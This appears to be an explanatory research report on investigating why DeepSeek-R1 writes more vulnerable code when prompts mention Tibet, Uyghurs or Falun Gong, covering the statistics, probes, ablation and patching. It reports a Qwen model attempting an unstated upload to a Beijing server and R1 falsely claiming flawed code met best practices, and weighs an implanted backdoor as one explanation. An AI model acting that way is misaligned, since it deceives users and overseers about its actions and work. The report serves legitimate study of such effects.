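# Using reasoning traces and model internals to find out why a language model's code gets worse

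## The question, the case behind it and the tools in brief

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Programmers use it to write code. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security firm CrowdStrike reported that this code had severe security flaws more often when the prompt named a group or place that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, even though the names were irrelevant to the coding task. In one comparison, the share of answers with a security flaw rose from 19% to 27.2%. CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to say why, and nobody outside DeepSeek has established the reason since.

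Related findings followed for other Chinese models. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested four of them in May 2026, and three wrote more flawed code when the user appeared to work for the US government, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). The fourth, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score in the test, below the one American model. In October the security company Hirundo reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced flawed applications in 70% of cases for a US defense contractor and 59% for a Chinese one, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). Both tests varied the customer rather than mentioning a forbidden topic, so their results may have a different explanation.

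CrowdStrike's comparison is already a kind of experiment. If two prompts are identical except for "based in Tibet" and the code differs reliably, the phrase caused the difference. But the comparison doesn't show what happens inside the model when an irrelevant phrase makes its code worse. The phrase might trigger something the model learned for refusing political questions, or it might only lead to a less thorough plan, and the finished code would look much the same either way.

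### What published weights make possible

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. R1 has 671 billion of them. Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which takes in text and sends text back. DeepSeek published R1's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

An API hides a model's weights, and the company may also filter what passes between the customer and the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited R1 through DeepSeek's own API. In some cases a filter blocked the answer, and the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A test of code security run through that API could not separate what the model wrote from what a filter did to it, so CrowdStrike ran the raw weights.

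Raw weights still carry the effects of censorship training, which makes a model refuse, evade or take an approved line on political topics. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills rather than adding a detachable filter. Censorship training could therefore, in principle, also disturb the code a model writes for something unrelated to politics, such as a login form.

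Investigators who run a copy of the model on their own machine can repeat a prompt hundreds of times under fixed settings. They can also record the numbers inside the model as it runs, and overwrite some of them partway through to see how the output changes. An ordinary API doesn't let them record or overwrite these numbers.

Versions of the same model can behave differently, though. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model from R1's family that the US company Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship. One version stored each weight in 16 bits, the other in 8 to save memory. The 8-bit version refused ten clusters of topics, none of which the 16-bit version refused. An investigator who demonstrates the coding effect on one version and examines the internals of the other may be studying two different behaviours.

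R1's weights are already public, but this kind of access may be more limited for newer models. The Bulgarian site Actualno reported in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* that DeepSeek has announced it may withhold the weights of models at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area such as cybercrime.

### From prompt to trace to code

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace or chain of thought. When asked for code to process payments, R1 produces an opening marker, perhaps several hundred words about which database to use and which inputs to check, a closing marker, and then the code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, describes how DeepSeek trained an experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, to do this by rewarding correct final answers and rewarding the model for putting its working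 between the markers. The training did not score the content of the working. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added sample traces that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first-person style. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid style of the traces mostly reflects this engineering.

The same weights produce the trace and the code, by the same process. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software draws one and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. By the time the code begins, the trace is part of the input, so a trace that omits password hashing can lead to code without it. The prompt is still part of the input, so its word "Tibet" can affect the code either through the trace or directly, and a direct effect may not show in the trace.

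Traces on sensitive subjects vary a lot. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in R1's weights, reproduces a case in which the model reasons about how to handle a question on Tiananmen Square and then refuses it as too sensitive. The 8-bit Perplexity model left the trace empty and refused at once. CrowdStrike saw traces containing a full coding plan for a Falun Gong website or tool, followed by a refusal.

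### Layers, activations and directions

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's activation, a list of numbers that holds what the model has computed for that token so far. A 7-billion-parameter relative of R1 has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation, according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025). Across all layers, that is about 100,000 numbers per token. The average coding sample in DeepSeek's training data was about 7,400 tokens long, so a single answer of that length would produce roughly 750 million numbers.

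Each layer of this model also contains 28 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens into the current one. Heads are the only parts of the network that move information between positions in the text. If "Tibet" in the prompt changes a database query 3,000 tokens later, some set of heads carried the influence there, either directly or through the tokens in between.

Nobody can read 750 million numbers one at a time, so researchers look for directions, meaning lines in activation space along which some property varies. A simple example is a model whose activations have only three numbers, with the activation taken at the last token of each of four prompts.

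| Prompt | Activation | Score along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Login page | (1, 2, 1) | 1.4 |
| Login page for a firm in Tibet | (4, 2, 5) | 6.4 |
| Payment form | (3, 4, 1) | 2.6 |
| Payment form for a firm in Tibet | (6, 4, 5) | 7.6 |

The activations for the two Tibet prompts average (5, 3, 5), and those for the two plain prompts average (2, 3, 1). Subtracting gives (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). An activation's score is the sum of each of its numbers multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The second row scores 0.6 × 4 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. Both Tibet prompts score above 6 and both plain ones below 3. The middle number, which changes only with the task, does not affect the score.

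In a real model, the sensitivity direction separates politically sensitive prompts from matched neutral ones, and the refusal direction separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. The direction in the toy example can't yet be called a sensitivity direction, because with only these four prompts it could just as well represent "mentions a place" or "is a longer prompt". An investigator would need other prompts, such as ones about a firm in Norway, to distinguish these possibilities.

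### Four tools, and what kind of evidence each gives

Trace reading means comparing the reasoning traces a model writes with and without the trigger, the irrelevant phrase suspected of making the code worse. The investigator looks for shorter plans, missing security steps or remarks about politics.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. In the example, the rule "a score above 4.5 means Tibet" would work as a probe.

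Directional ablation removes one direction from the activations while the model runs. It changes both activations in the first two rows of the table to (0.16, 2, −0.12), so the two prompts no longer differ at that point in the model. The investigator then checks whether the code recovers.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher can take the run with the trigger and replace (4, 2, 5) at one layer and one token with (1, 2, 1) from the run without it. The run then continues, and the researcher checks whether the code comes out as it does without the trigger. Repeating this across layers, tokens and heads shows which of them carry the difference between the two runs.

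Trace reading and probes, used as described here, show only what correlates with the bad code, and such a correlation can mean little. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports probes trained on nine open-weight models that separated political prompts from neutral ones perfectly at every layer examined. In the model used for control tests, probes also separated food prompts from technology prompts perfectly, and even separated two groups of prompts whose labels had been shuffled at random. With 48 prompts and thousands of numbers for each, a classifier can nearly always find a boundary between two groups. Better tests exist, but even a sound probe establishes only that the information is present. A model could represent Tibet as a sensitive subject without using that information when it writes code.

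Ablation and patching are interventions, so they can give evidence of cause. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a follow-up to Frank's study, added or subtracted varying amounts of a sensitivity direction at a single layer. On prompts about Tiananmen Square, the refusal rate fell from 100% to zero as the amount increased. Refusals are easier to count than security flaws, and the result does not automatically carry over to code. A large enough push in any direction can also garble the output, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence until the investigator has tried random directions of the same size.

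### Mechanism, training cause and intent

Reports about Chinese models often fail to separate three questions: what happens inside the model when the trigger is present, what in its training produced that, and what the developer wanted.

A dispute from October 2026 is a good example. The Canadian developer Cohere found that an Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to upload a test string to a server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had ruled out using external tools. This first looked like a threat to users' data, as The Indian Express recounts in *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*. Outside researchers guessed that if Alibaba's practice environments routinely stored files on the company's own cloud servers in China, the model would have learned to save files there by default. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang conceded that intention is hard to assign. The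 upload attempt was observed, but the cloud-storage explanation was only a hypothesis about training, and neither established what Alibaba had intended.

CrowdStrike was more cautious: it reported the flaws, suggested that training for political conformity might have produced them unintentionally, and called it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Booz Allen also said its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion. In Hirundo's result, the gap between American and Chinese customers disappeared after a change to the model's parameters, which suggests that the gap depended on something in the weights. The result does not identify the computation involved or how it arose.

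Answering one of these questions only loosely constrains the answers to the others. Suppose that ablating the sensitivity direction brings R1's vulnerability rate back to normal. This would tell us about the mechanism, namely that the extra flaws depend on that direction. Censorship training could have created that dependence by accident, which this report calls spillover. A developer could also have created it on purpose as an implanted backdoor, which is behaviour deliberately trained into a model so that it appears only when a trigger is present. The ablation result would be consistent with either explanation. Even good evidence about the training data would leave some doubt about motive, because carelessness and intent can produce the same data.

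### R1 and the smaller models distilled from it

"DeepSeek-R1" can refer to models of very different sizes. The full R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which selects 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token. At one byte per parameter, it needs 671 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek also released six distilled models, which were trained on R1's outputs and have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a single graphics card.

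DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning existing open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, rather than by shrinking R1 itself. The fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, about 600,000 of these were reasoning samples that came from an intermediate version of R1. The full model then went through a further stage of training, which rewarded helpful and harmless answers, but the distilled models did not. The Qwen-based models may also have inherited political habits from Qwen, which is itself a Chinese model.

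CrowdStrike tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama version as well as the full R1, and found largely the same coding effect in it, often more extreme. If that holds up, the effect doesn't require R1's last training stage, and the samples or the base model must be enough to produce it. But a model trained on another model's outputs doesn't always inherit its behavior. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of V4 Flash, a later DeepSeek model. Semafor reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that, when asked about Uyghur detention camps, V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence for them, while CTGT's model answered that the evidence showed internment. The difference may be partly because CTGT aimed its training at financial reasoning.

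Most published work on the internals of R1 used the small models because they cost less to study. Frank's experiments include the 7-billion-parameter version. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) found a direction in that same model linked to "thought suppression", where the model skips the reasoning trace on sensitive questions. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes the full R1 but analyses the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama versions. These studies concern refusals and styles of reasoning, not whether a political trigger also worsens the 7-billion-parameter model's code. CrowdStrike did not report a measurement of that either.

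## First establish that the code gets worse

An investigator should check that R1's code really does get worse before looking inside the model for the cause. The public evidence is limited. CrowdStrike ran one large experiment and published a few percentages from it without the raw data, and two researchers who tried to repeat it on a smaller scale found no effect.

### CrowdStrike's experiment

CrowdStrike compiled 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access, web development and cryptography. It kept the tasks the same and varied only the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request). Every version began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". CrowdStrike then added a context, a political reference, both or neither. One version ended "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

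There were 121 of these configurations. CrowdStrike did not explain that total, but its list of phrases suggests a breakdown. The list has 12 contexts and 9 political options, counting "none" as one of each, which makes 108 combinations. It also has 13 named organisations, which would bring the total to 121 if each appeared once, without a political phrase. If this inference is right, "based in Tibet" appeared in 12 configurations, which matters below.

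Combining 50 tasks with 121 configurations gave 6,050 prompts. The researchers sent each prompt to each model five times, for 30,250 answers per model. A second language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

R1's baseline vulnerability rate, with no added phrase, is 19%. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives a baseline of 16% for one of the Western open models in the test. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when it was told that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline; the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points. The company gave no rates for prompts that mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs, or for the distilled 70-billion-parameter model, where the effect was often stronger.

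The Hacker News' *Chinese DeepSeek-R1 AI Generates Insecure Code When Prompts Mention Tibet or Uyghurs* (2025) describes two examples. In one, R1 was asked to write a PHP program that handles payment notifications from PayPal. Its code was secure when the prompt named no customer. When the prompt said the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret keys directly into the code, read user-supplied data in an unsafe way and produced invalid PHP. Its response nevertheless stated that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

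The other example came from a follow-up study, which used a longer prompt designed to combine several triggers. CrowdStrike asked R1 for an app where members of a Uyghur community could register and log in, with a panel for administrators. R1 wrote a working app but left out authentication, so anyone could open the administrators' panel. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the apps, passwords had weak hashing (the scrambling that protects stored passwords) or none. CrowdStrike also asked for a football fan club's website, and those versions had much milder flaws.

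These examples show what the flaws look like, but they are weak evidence that the phrase caused them. If 19% of answers are flawed regardless of the phrase, about 15% of pairs (0.81 × 0.19) will have a secure neutral answer and a flawed Tibet answer by chance, and there were 50 tasks to choose from. The fan-club comparison is stronger evidence because it was repeated, but CrowdStrike didn't publish the number of repeats or the fan club's failure rates.

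### The September figures

The Washington Post had reported on the research two months earlier, in September 2025, with different numbers. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the article as saying that requests for programs to run industrial control systems produced flawed code 22.8% of the time, or 42.1% if the systems were for the Islamic State. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* adds that DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for American clients. The figures probably come from the same experiment, since CrowdStrike discussed the project at its Fal.Con 2025 conference, in a session later released as *Prompted to Fail* (2025).

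In the November result, the prompt behind the 27.2% adds both an industrial control system and Tibet to the baseline. If 22.8% is the rate for a control system with no place named, then the control system accounts for 3.8 points of the 8.2-point increase and Tibet for only 4.4. The 22.8% figure is consistent with a single configuration, which yields 50 × 5 = 250 answers, since 22.8% is exactly 57 of 250 and 27.2% is exactly 68.

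The Islamic State figure of 42.1% can't come from 250 answers, because 105 flawed answers would be 42.0% and 106 would be 42.4%. CrowdStrike probably left out refusals. R1 refused 61% of requests made on behalf of the Islamic State, which would leave about 98 answers to score.

The largest published increase involves a group that Western models won't help either, so whatever happens inside R1 may not be limited to topics that are sensitive in China.

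### How strong the 27.2% figure is

CrowdStrike wrote that several phrases produced statistically significant deviations, but did not name the test or give its results. The published percentages are enough for a rough calculation.

Suppose the baseline also had 250 answers. The combined vulnerability rate of the two groups is 23.1%, so the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its random variation) is √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250), or 3.8 points. The observed gap of 8.2 points is 2.2 times the standard error. If the phrase had no effect, a gap at least this big in either direction would occur about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03).

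The Tibet result would be reasonable evidence if it were the only comparison, but CrowdStrike had 120 configurations to compare with the baseline and chose which one to publish. If none of the phrases had any effect, chance alone would produce about 3.6 gaps at least this large on average. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0004. The Tibet result's p-value is far above that. A configuration with 250 answers would need a vulnerability rate of about 33% to pass.

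| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard errors | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet vs. baseline | 8.2 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| The same, if the baseline were known exactly | 8.2 | 3.3 | 0.001 |
| Control system in Tibet vs. control system alone | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Islamic State control system vs. control system alone | 19.3 | 3.6 | 0.0003 |
| Needed after correction | – | 3.5 | 0.0004 |

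The third row is the fairest test of the word "Tibet", and the difference there can't be distinguished from chance. Only the Islamic State difference can be, and only narrowly. That comparison is between the minority of requests that R1 accepted and nearly all requests in the other group, and the accepted ones may have been unusual.

Uren suspected that the report was "cherry-picking particularly egregious results", since it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other contexts. A much larger study shows that the most extreme result among many groups is poor evidence by itself. Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, analysed 30.7 million programs that seven Western models wrote after being assigned an irrelevant gender, country or occupation. For each model and each of two benchmarks, they measured how much the results varied from one identity to another.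 Results varied most between countries in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. They then shuffled the results at random within each task 1,000 times to see how much spread chance would produce. For countries, the observed spread was typically the same as the spread from chance (a ratio of 1.00). The spread between countries had been widest because there was less data on each one. The study measured correctness and coding style rather than security, and included no Chinese models, so it doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's finding.

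The unpublished data could be much more convincing. If "based in Tibet" appeared in 12 configurations, the data include 3,000 answers with that phrase and 3,000 with the same contexts but no place named. An average gap of 4.4 points between those groups would be about 3.9 standard errors, which would be significant even after the strict correction. CrowdStrike may have run such a test, and publishing it would settle much of the doubt about whether the gap is due to chance.

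### Whether the judge could have created the gap

All these calculations depend on the judge's verdicts being correct. To check them, a human annotator at CrowdStrike scored 85 randomly selected answers. The judge was right about whether an answer was vulnerable in 91% of cases, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms) of 0.89.

These numbers imply roughly 77 correct verdicts and 8 errors. The annotator and the judge both called about 32 answers vulnerable, which is 38% of the sample and twice R1's baseline rate. The sample may have included answers from weaker models, or the check may have counted milder flaws. In either case, the judge's accuracy could be different on the answers behind the 19% and 27.2% figures.

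Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a rate for a judge's errors. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, here the share of vulnerable answers it flags, and its specificity, the share of secure answers it passes:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the 8 errors were half misses and half false alarms, sensitivity is 32/36, or 0.89, and specificity is 45/49, or 0.92. Correcting for these errors lowers the baseline from 19% to 13% and the Tibet rate from 27.2% to 24%. The true baseline would be about 5% if all 8 were false alarms and about 24% if all were misses, so 85 human scores leave the absolute rates quite uncertain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns more generally that corrections based on small human-labelled sets can be unstable.

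Judge errors affect the gap less than they affect the rates. If the judge errs equally often in both groups, its errors shrink the measured gap, and correcting for them widens it from 8.2 points to about 10. The main risk is a judge that is more likely to wrongly flag answers about Tibet. Suppose the true rate were 13% in both groups. If the judge wrongly flagged 8% of secure answers in the neutral group and 18% in the Tibet group, it would report rates of 19% and 27.2%, and the whole effect would come from the judge.

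The text around a piece of code can sway a model that is judging it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models identical code to check for vulnerabilities and changed only the surrounding text. One test attributed the code either to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. All eight models were susceptible to this kind of context, and they often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without finding the actual flaw. The study did not test political references. CrowdStrike did not say whether its judge saw the system prompt, but the code itself can also reveal the trigger, as in a Uyghur app titled "Uyghurs Unchained".

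### A replication that found nothing

Kroiz and Singh made the only published attempt to repeat the experiment, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They tried four approaches while in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

They started with a smaller version of the original, using two of the prominent triggers and a control phrase on 20 tasks, with five answers each. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and they saw no noticeable difference. They then had the judge answer a yes-or-no question instead, such as whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. Again they saw no difference.

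Next they tested general coding ability on problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and on custom problems styled after SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. R1 appeared to solve these normally, even when the prompt described a company that promotes Falun Gong ideology. It started refusing only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". Finally, they ran the triggers and the control on 282 prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark, and graded the code by static analysis, which searches source code for dangerous patterns without running it. They found no noticeable difference here either.

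A null result means little if the test was too small. The table shows the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a true rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

| Answers per group | Test | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Kroiz and Singh, LLM judge | 28% |
| 250 | CrowdStrike, one configuration | 59% |
| 282 | Kroiz and Singh, CyberSecEval 4 | 64% |
| 413 | Size needed for 80% power | 80% |

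Even if CrowdStrike's figure is exactly right, a test with 100 answers per group would miss the effect nearly three times out of four. If Tibet adds only 4.4 points to the control-system rate, that test has about 11% power, and 80% power would require about 1,500 answers per group.

The CyberSecEval result is less informative than its 64% suggests, because that figure assumes perfect grading and static analysis makes many errors. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two popular analysers with human reviews of 1,080 code samples written by GPT-4o. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable samples and Semgrep 54%. The paper's figures imply that CodeQL also wrongly flagged about 11% of the secure samples and Semgrep about 32%. With error rates like these, a true gap of 8.2 points would show up as less than 2 points,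 and a comparison with 282 answers per group would have less than a 10% chance of detecting it.

CyberSecEval has its own analyser, the Insecure Code Detector, which may do no better. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a test in which it classified 60.9% of samples correctly, compared with 50.2% for CodeQL and 95.5% for a small language model fine-tuned as a judge.

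A commenter on the post noticed that the vulnerability rate in one of the judged tests was 85% even without a trigger. Kroiz and Singh thought the tasks might have been too difficult or the judge's instructions poor, since neither had a security background. Another commenter read the baseline answers and agreed with the judge that the code was very insecure. Either way, the rate had little room to rise. CrowdStrike's result corresponds to multiplying the odds of a flaw by 1.6, which would raise a rate of 85% only to 90%. With 100 answers per group, the test would have about a 19% chance of detecting that increase.

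Together, these tests are evidence against a very large effect, such as a doubling of the vulnerability rate across most tasks. They are compatible with both the reported effect and no effect. Kroiz and Singh similarly wrote that their lack of success might be an artifact of their approach.

### No test on newer DeepSeek models

As of December 2026, no other replication on R1 appears to have been published, nor any test of whether these trigger phrases affect the security of code from DeepSeek's V3 or V4 models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, but these measured capabilities such as mathematics and software engineering. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) measured the security of code from V4.1 Flash, but to compare methods for making generated code safer.

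The question is still relevant to V4, because its political restrictions remain. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often models comply with requests to write about various claims. V4 Flash complied for 96% of harmless claims but only 18% of factually grounded claims critical of China. V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the critical claims than for the harmless ones. Whether these restrictions affect code is unknown.

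### Checks to run before opening the model

The prompts should differ in only one phrase, such as "an industrial control system based in Tibet" in one and "an industrial control system based in Norway" in the other, so that neither the control system nor the prompt's length affects the comparison.

One control phrase isn't enough, because harmless wording can change code too. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that the grammatical make-up of a prompt affects the security of code from open models. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding irrelevant descriptions of the user, such as nationality and experience, to programming problems. The correctness of Gemini 2.5 Pro's code fell by 1.5 points on average, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose by 3.4 to 5.7 points. Neither model is Chinese, and neither showed a systematic pattern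 in security flaws. An investigator could test about 20 neutral places and organisations and measure how much the vulnerability rate varies among them. A political trigger is interesting only if its rate falls clearly outside that range. Including groups that are disreputable everywhere, such as the Islamic State, would help show whether the effect is specific to Chinese politics.

The judge should see the code without the system prompt, and with any mention of the trigger removed from comments, names and page titles. A static analyser should grade the same answers, because the surrounding story doesn't affect its results. But if the analyser alone finds no difference, that is only weak evidence that there is none. Human reviewers who don't know which group an answer came from should also score a sample from each group, ideally a few hundred answers in total, to check whether the judge makes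 more false alarms on one group than the other.

The investigator also has to decide in advance how to count refusals. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. If 100 such requests produced 45 refusals and 15 flawed programs among the 55 answers, the vulnerability rate would be 27% of answers but 15% of requests, one above the 19% baseline and the other below it. The definition used here, a share of code answers, gives 27%. It is best to report the refusal rate as well, because the model may refuse some kinds of task more than others, which would change the mix of tasks it answers.

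The evaluation also needs a rule for scoring code that doesn't run. A program that never starts is hard to exploit, so counting it as secure would hide a decline in quality. In one test in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, a method for improving security cut the share of applications that attacks could exploit from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, because some applications no longer started.

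Answers to the same task tend to resemble each other, so the analysis should treat tasks, rather than answers, as the independent units. Suppose a trigger makes 4 of 50 tasks go from always secure to always flawed and does not change the other 46. The average flaw rate rises by 8 percentage points. With 3,000 answers per group, that rise is more than 7 standard errors if every answer is treated as independent. Averaging the 50 per-task differences instead gives a standard error of 3.9 points, so the rise is only about 2 standard errors. Collecting more answers to the same tasks would not reduce this uncertainty, because it is about whether other tasks would behave like those four.

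Clustering by task can also strengthen a result. If the same tasks are difficult with and without the trigger, comparing each task with itself removes the variation in difficulty from the standard error. CrowdStrike published no results by task, so the 2.2 standard errors calculated above could be too high or too low. Eren and colleagues' shuffling method is also useful because it tests whether the trigger changed anything on these particular tasks.

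The investigator should run these tests on the exact copy of the model they will later examine, because copies can differ by host as well as by numerical precision. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked R1 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and found that its answers diverged from those of a group of mostly Western models. The version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show this divergence. The investigator should therefore record the source of the weights, their precision and the host.

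A workable plan would be 300 tasks with five answers each, which gives 1,500 answers per group and roughly 80% power to detect a gap of 4.4 points before adjusting for clustering. The investigator should name one main comparison beforehand, such as Tibet against the average of the neutral places, so that it needs no correction for the 120 other comparisons. The investigator can then use pilot runs to find and remove tasks that the model nearly always gets wrong, as long as this happens before anyone looks at the results with the trigger.

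## The possible causes and what each predicts

Suppose the checks above confirm that "based in Tibet" makes R1's code worse. Several processes inside the model could cause this, and an investigator who searches hundreds of millions of activation values will find something that seems to support almost any of them, so it is best to write down what each explanation predicts before reading any activations. The investigator can test most of the predictions with prompts alone, which takes much less work than reading activations.

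The four explanations below describe what happens during a single run. How training put the process there is a separate question.

### Four paths from the phrase to the flaw

One possible cause is a partly suppressed refusal. The word "Tibet" may activate the same features (directions that represent a recognisable property) that make R1 refuse questions about Tibetan independence. Attention heads would then copy this signal forward to the tokens of the plan and the code. A coding request isn't political enough to trigger an outright refusal, but the signal may still make brief or evasive text more likely at each step. The finished program would then lack parts, such as the check that a visitor has logged in. Something like this is plausible because, in some of the traces that CrowdStrike read, R1 wrote that helping Falun Gong "might be against policies" and then planned the code anyway.

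The model may write worse code because an irrelevant detail distracts it, whether or not that detail is political. A payment form doesn't depend on the customer's location, but the model may spend part of its reasoning trace considering whether the location matters. When the first results appeared on Slashdot, one commenter predicted this and suggested that a member of the Monty Python film crew might get equally bad code.

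The phrase could also trigger a negative association. A language model continues text in the way its training data makes likely, so a phrase that suggests an amateur programmer, or a client who deserves poor service, may lead to poorer work. CrowdStrike suggested an explanation of this kind, emergent misalignment, in which narrow training harms a model's behaviour in unrelated tasks. On this account, R1 learned to associate "Falun Gong" with negative characteristics, which led it to write insecure code. Censorship training may have taught R1 the association, but the model does not need to be censoring anything while it writes the code.

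The remaining possible cause is a dedicated trigger circuit, a set of attention heads and directions that makes insecure code more likely when particular phrases appear and does little else. An implanted backdoor would probably look like this.

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, and other experts gave the Washington Post three explanations in September 2025, which Slashdot quotes. The first was deliberate sabotage under government directives, which would fit a trigger circuit. The second was uneven training data. Code from Tibet or Xinjiang might have been written by less experienced developers or tampered with, while American code might be cleaner. The third was that a model told that a region is rebellious might infer, without instructions, that it should write flawed code. In the second and third explanations, the model associates the region with something bad, either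 poor code or an undeserving client. Tom's Hardware adds the possibility that DeepSeek was trying harder to win American customers. It also quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who said people had worried about such behaviour "largely without evidence".

The training-data explanation is weak in one respect, because most public code isn't labeled with its intended users, and so there is probably very little code marked as being for Tibetans or Uyghurs for a model to learn from. A model is more likely to pick up an association from ordinary writing about these groups.

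### How much irrelevant text harms a model

Research on distraction goes back at least to 2023, when Shi and colleagues showed that irrelevant information could substantially lower models' accuracy in arithmetic. Others later got similar results with filler text and even blank space. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) review this work and report a broader experiment. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks and compared eight models' answers with and without them.

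Average accuracy usually changed little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's moved by only 0.2 points on three benchmarks, though it fell by 5.9 points on the fourth, a test of factual recall. Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, but it rose on some and fell on others, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Different models also got different questions wrong. Even ten made-up tokens changed some answers.

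In a study with 50 tasks, changes like these might not cancel. Suppose a phrase shifts the vulnerability rate by 22 points on ten tasks, up or down at random. The average over all 50 would then typically move by about 1.4 points (22 × √10 / 50), even though the phrase doesn't make code worse in general. Distraction could therefore account for part of a 4.4-point gap, but hardly for an 8.2-point gap. Distraction should also matter less for a reasoning model. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reason step by step, the average change per question on one benchmark fell from 4.3 points to 1.3.

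Longer, more natural distractors can lower scores more. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added a random document to each task from 11 tests. The mean score of R1-0528, an updated version of R1, fell from 75.8 to 64.3. Its harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores, fell from 72.4 to 54.1. The model lost about 6 points on competition mathematics and 5 on science questions, but 27 on a simulated airline service desk. The ordinary mean for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 fell from 48.5 to 36.2. These effects are large, but a whole document is a much bigger distraction than three words about a customer.

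Distraction can also shorten the reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that irrelevant context shortened reasoning traces by up to 74% on the same problems. On a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the performance of four models fell by 9% to 15%. So a shorter trace after "Tibet" would not by itself be evidence of censorship.

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment, which measured code security directly on 145 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The model wrote a missing piece of a program, and the researchers ran a working exploit against the result. In one part of the study, the share of answers that worked but were exploitable rose by only 0.6 points when the researchers inserted irrelevant code into the context. Appending as much as 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised it by at most 0.9 points. A single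 insecure example raised it by 6.3 points, even though the context also showed the correct safeguard.

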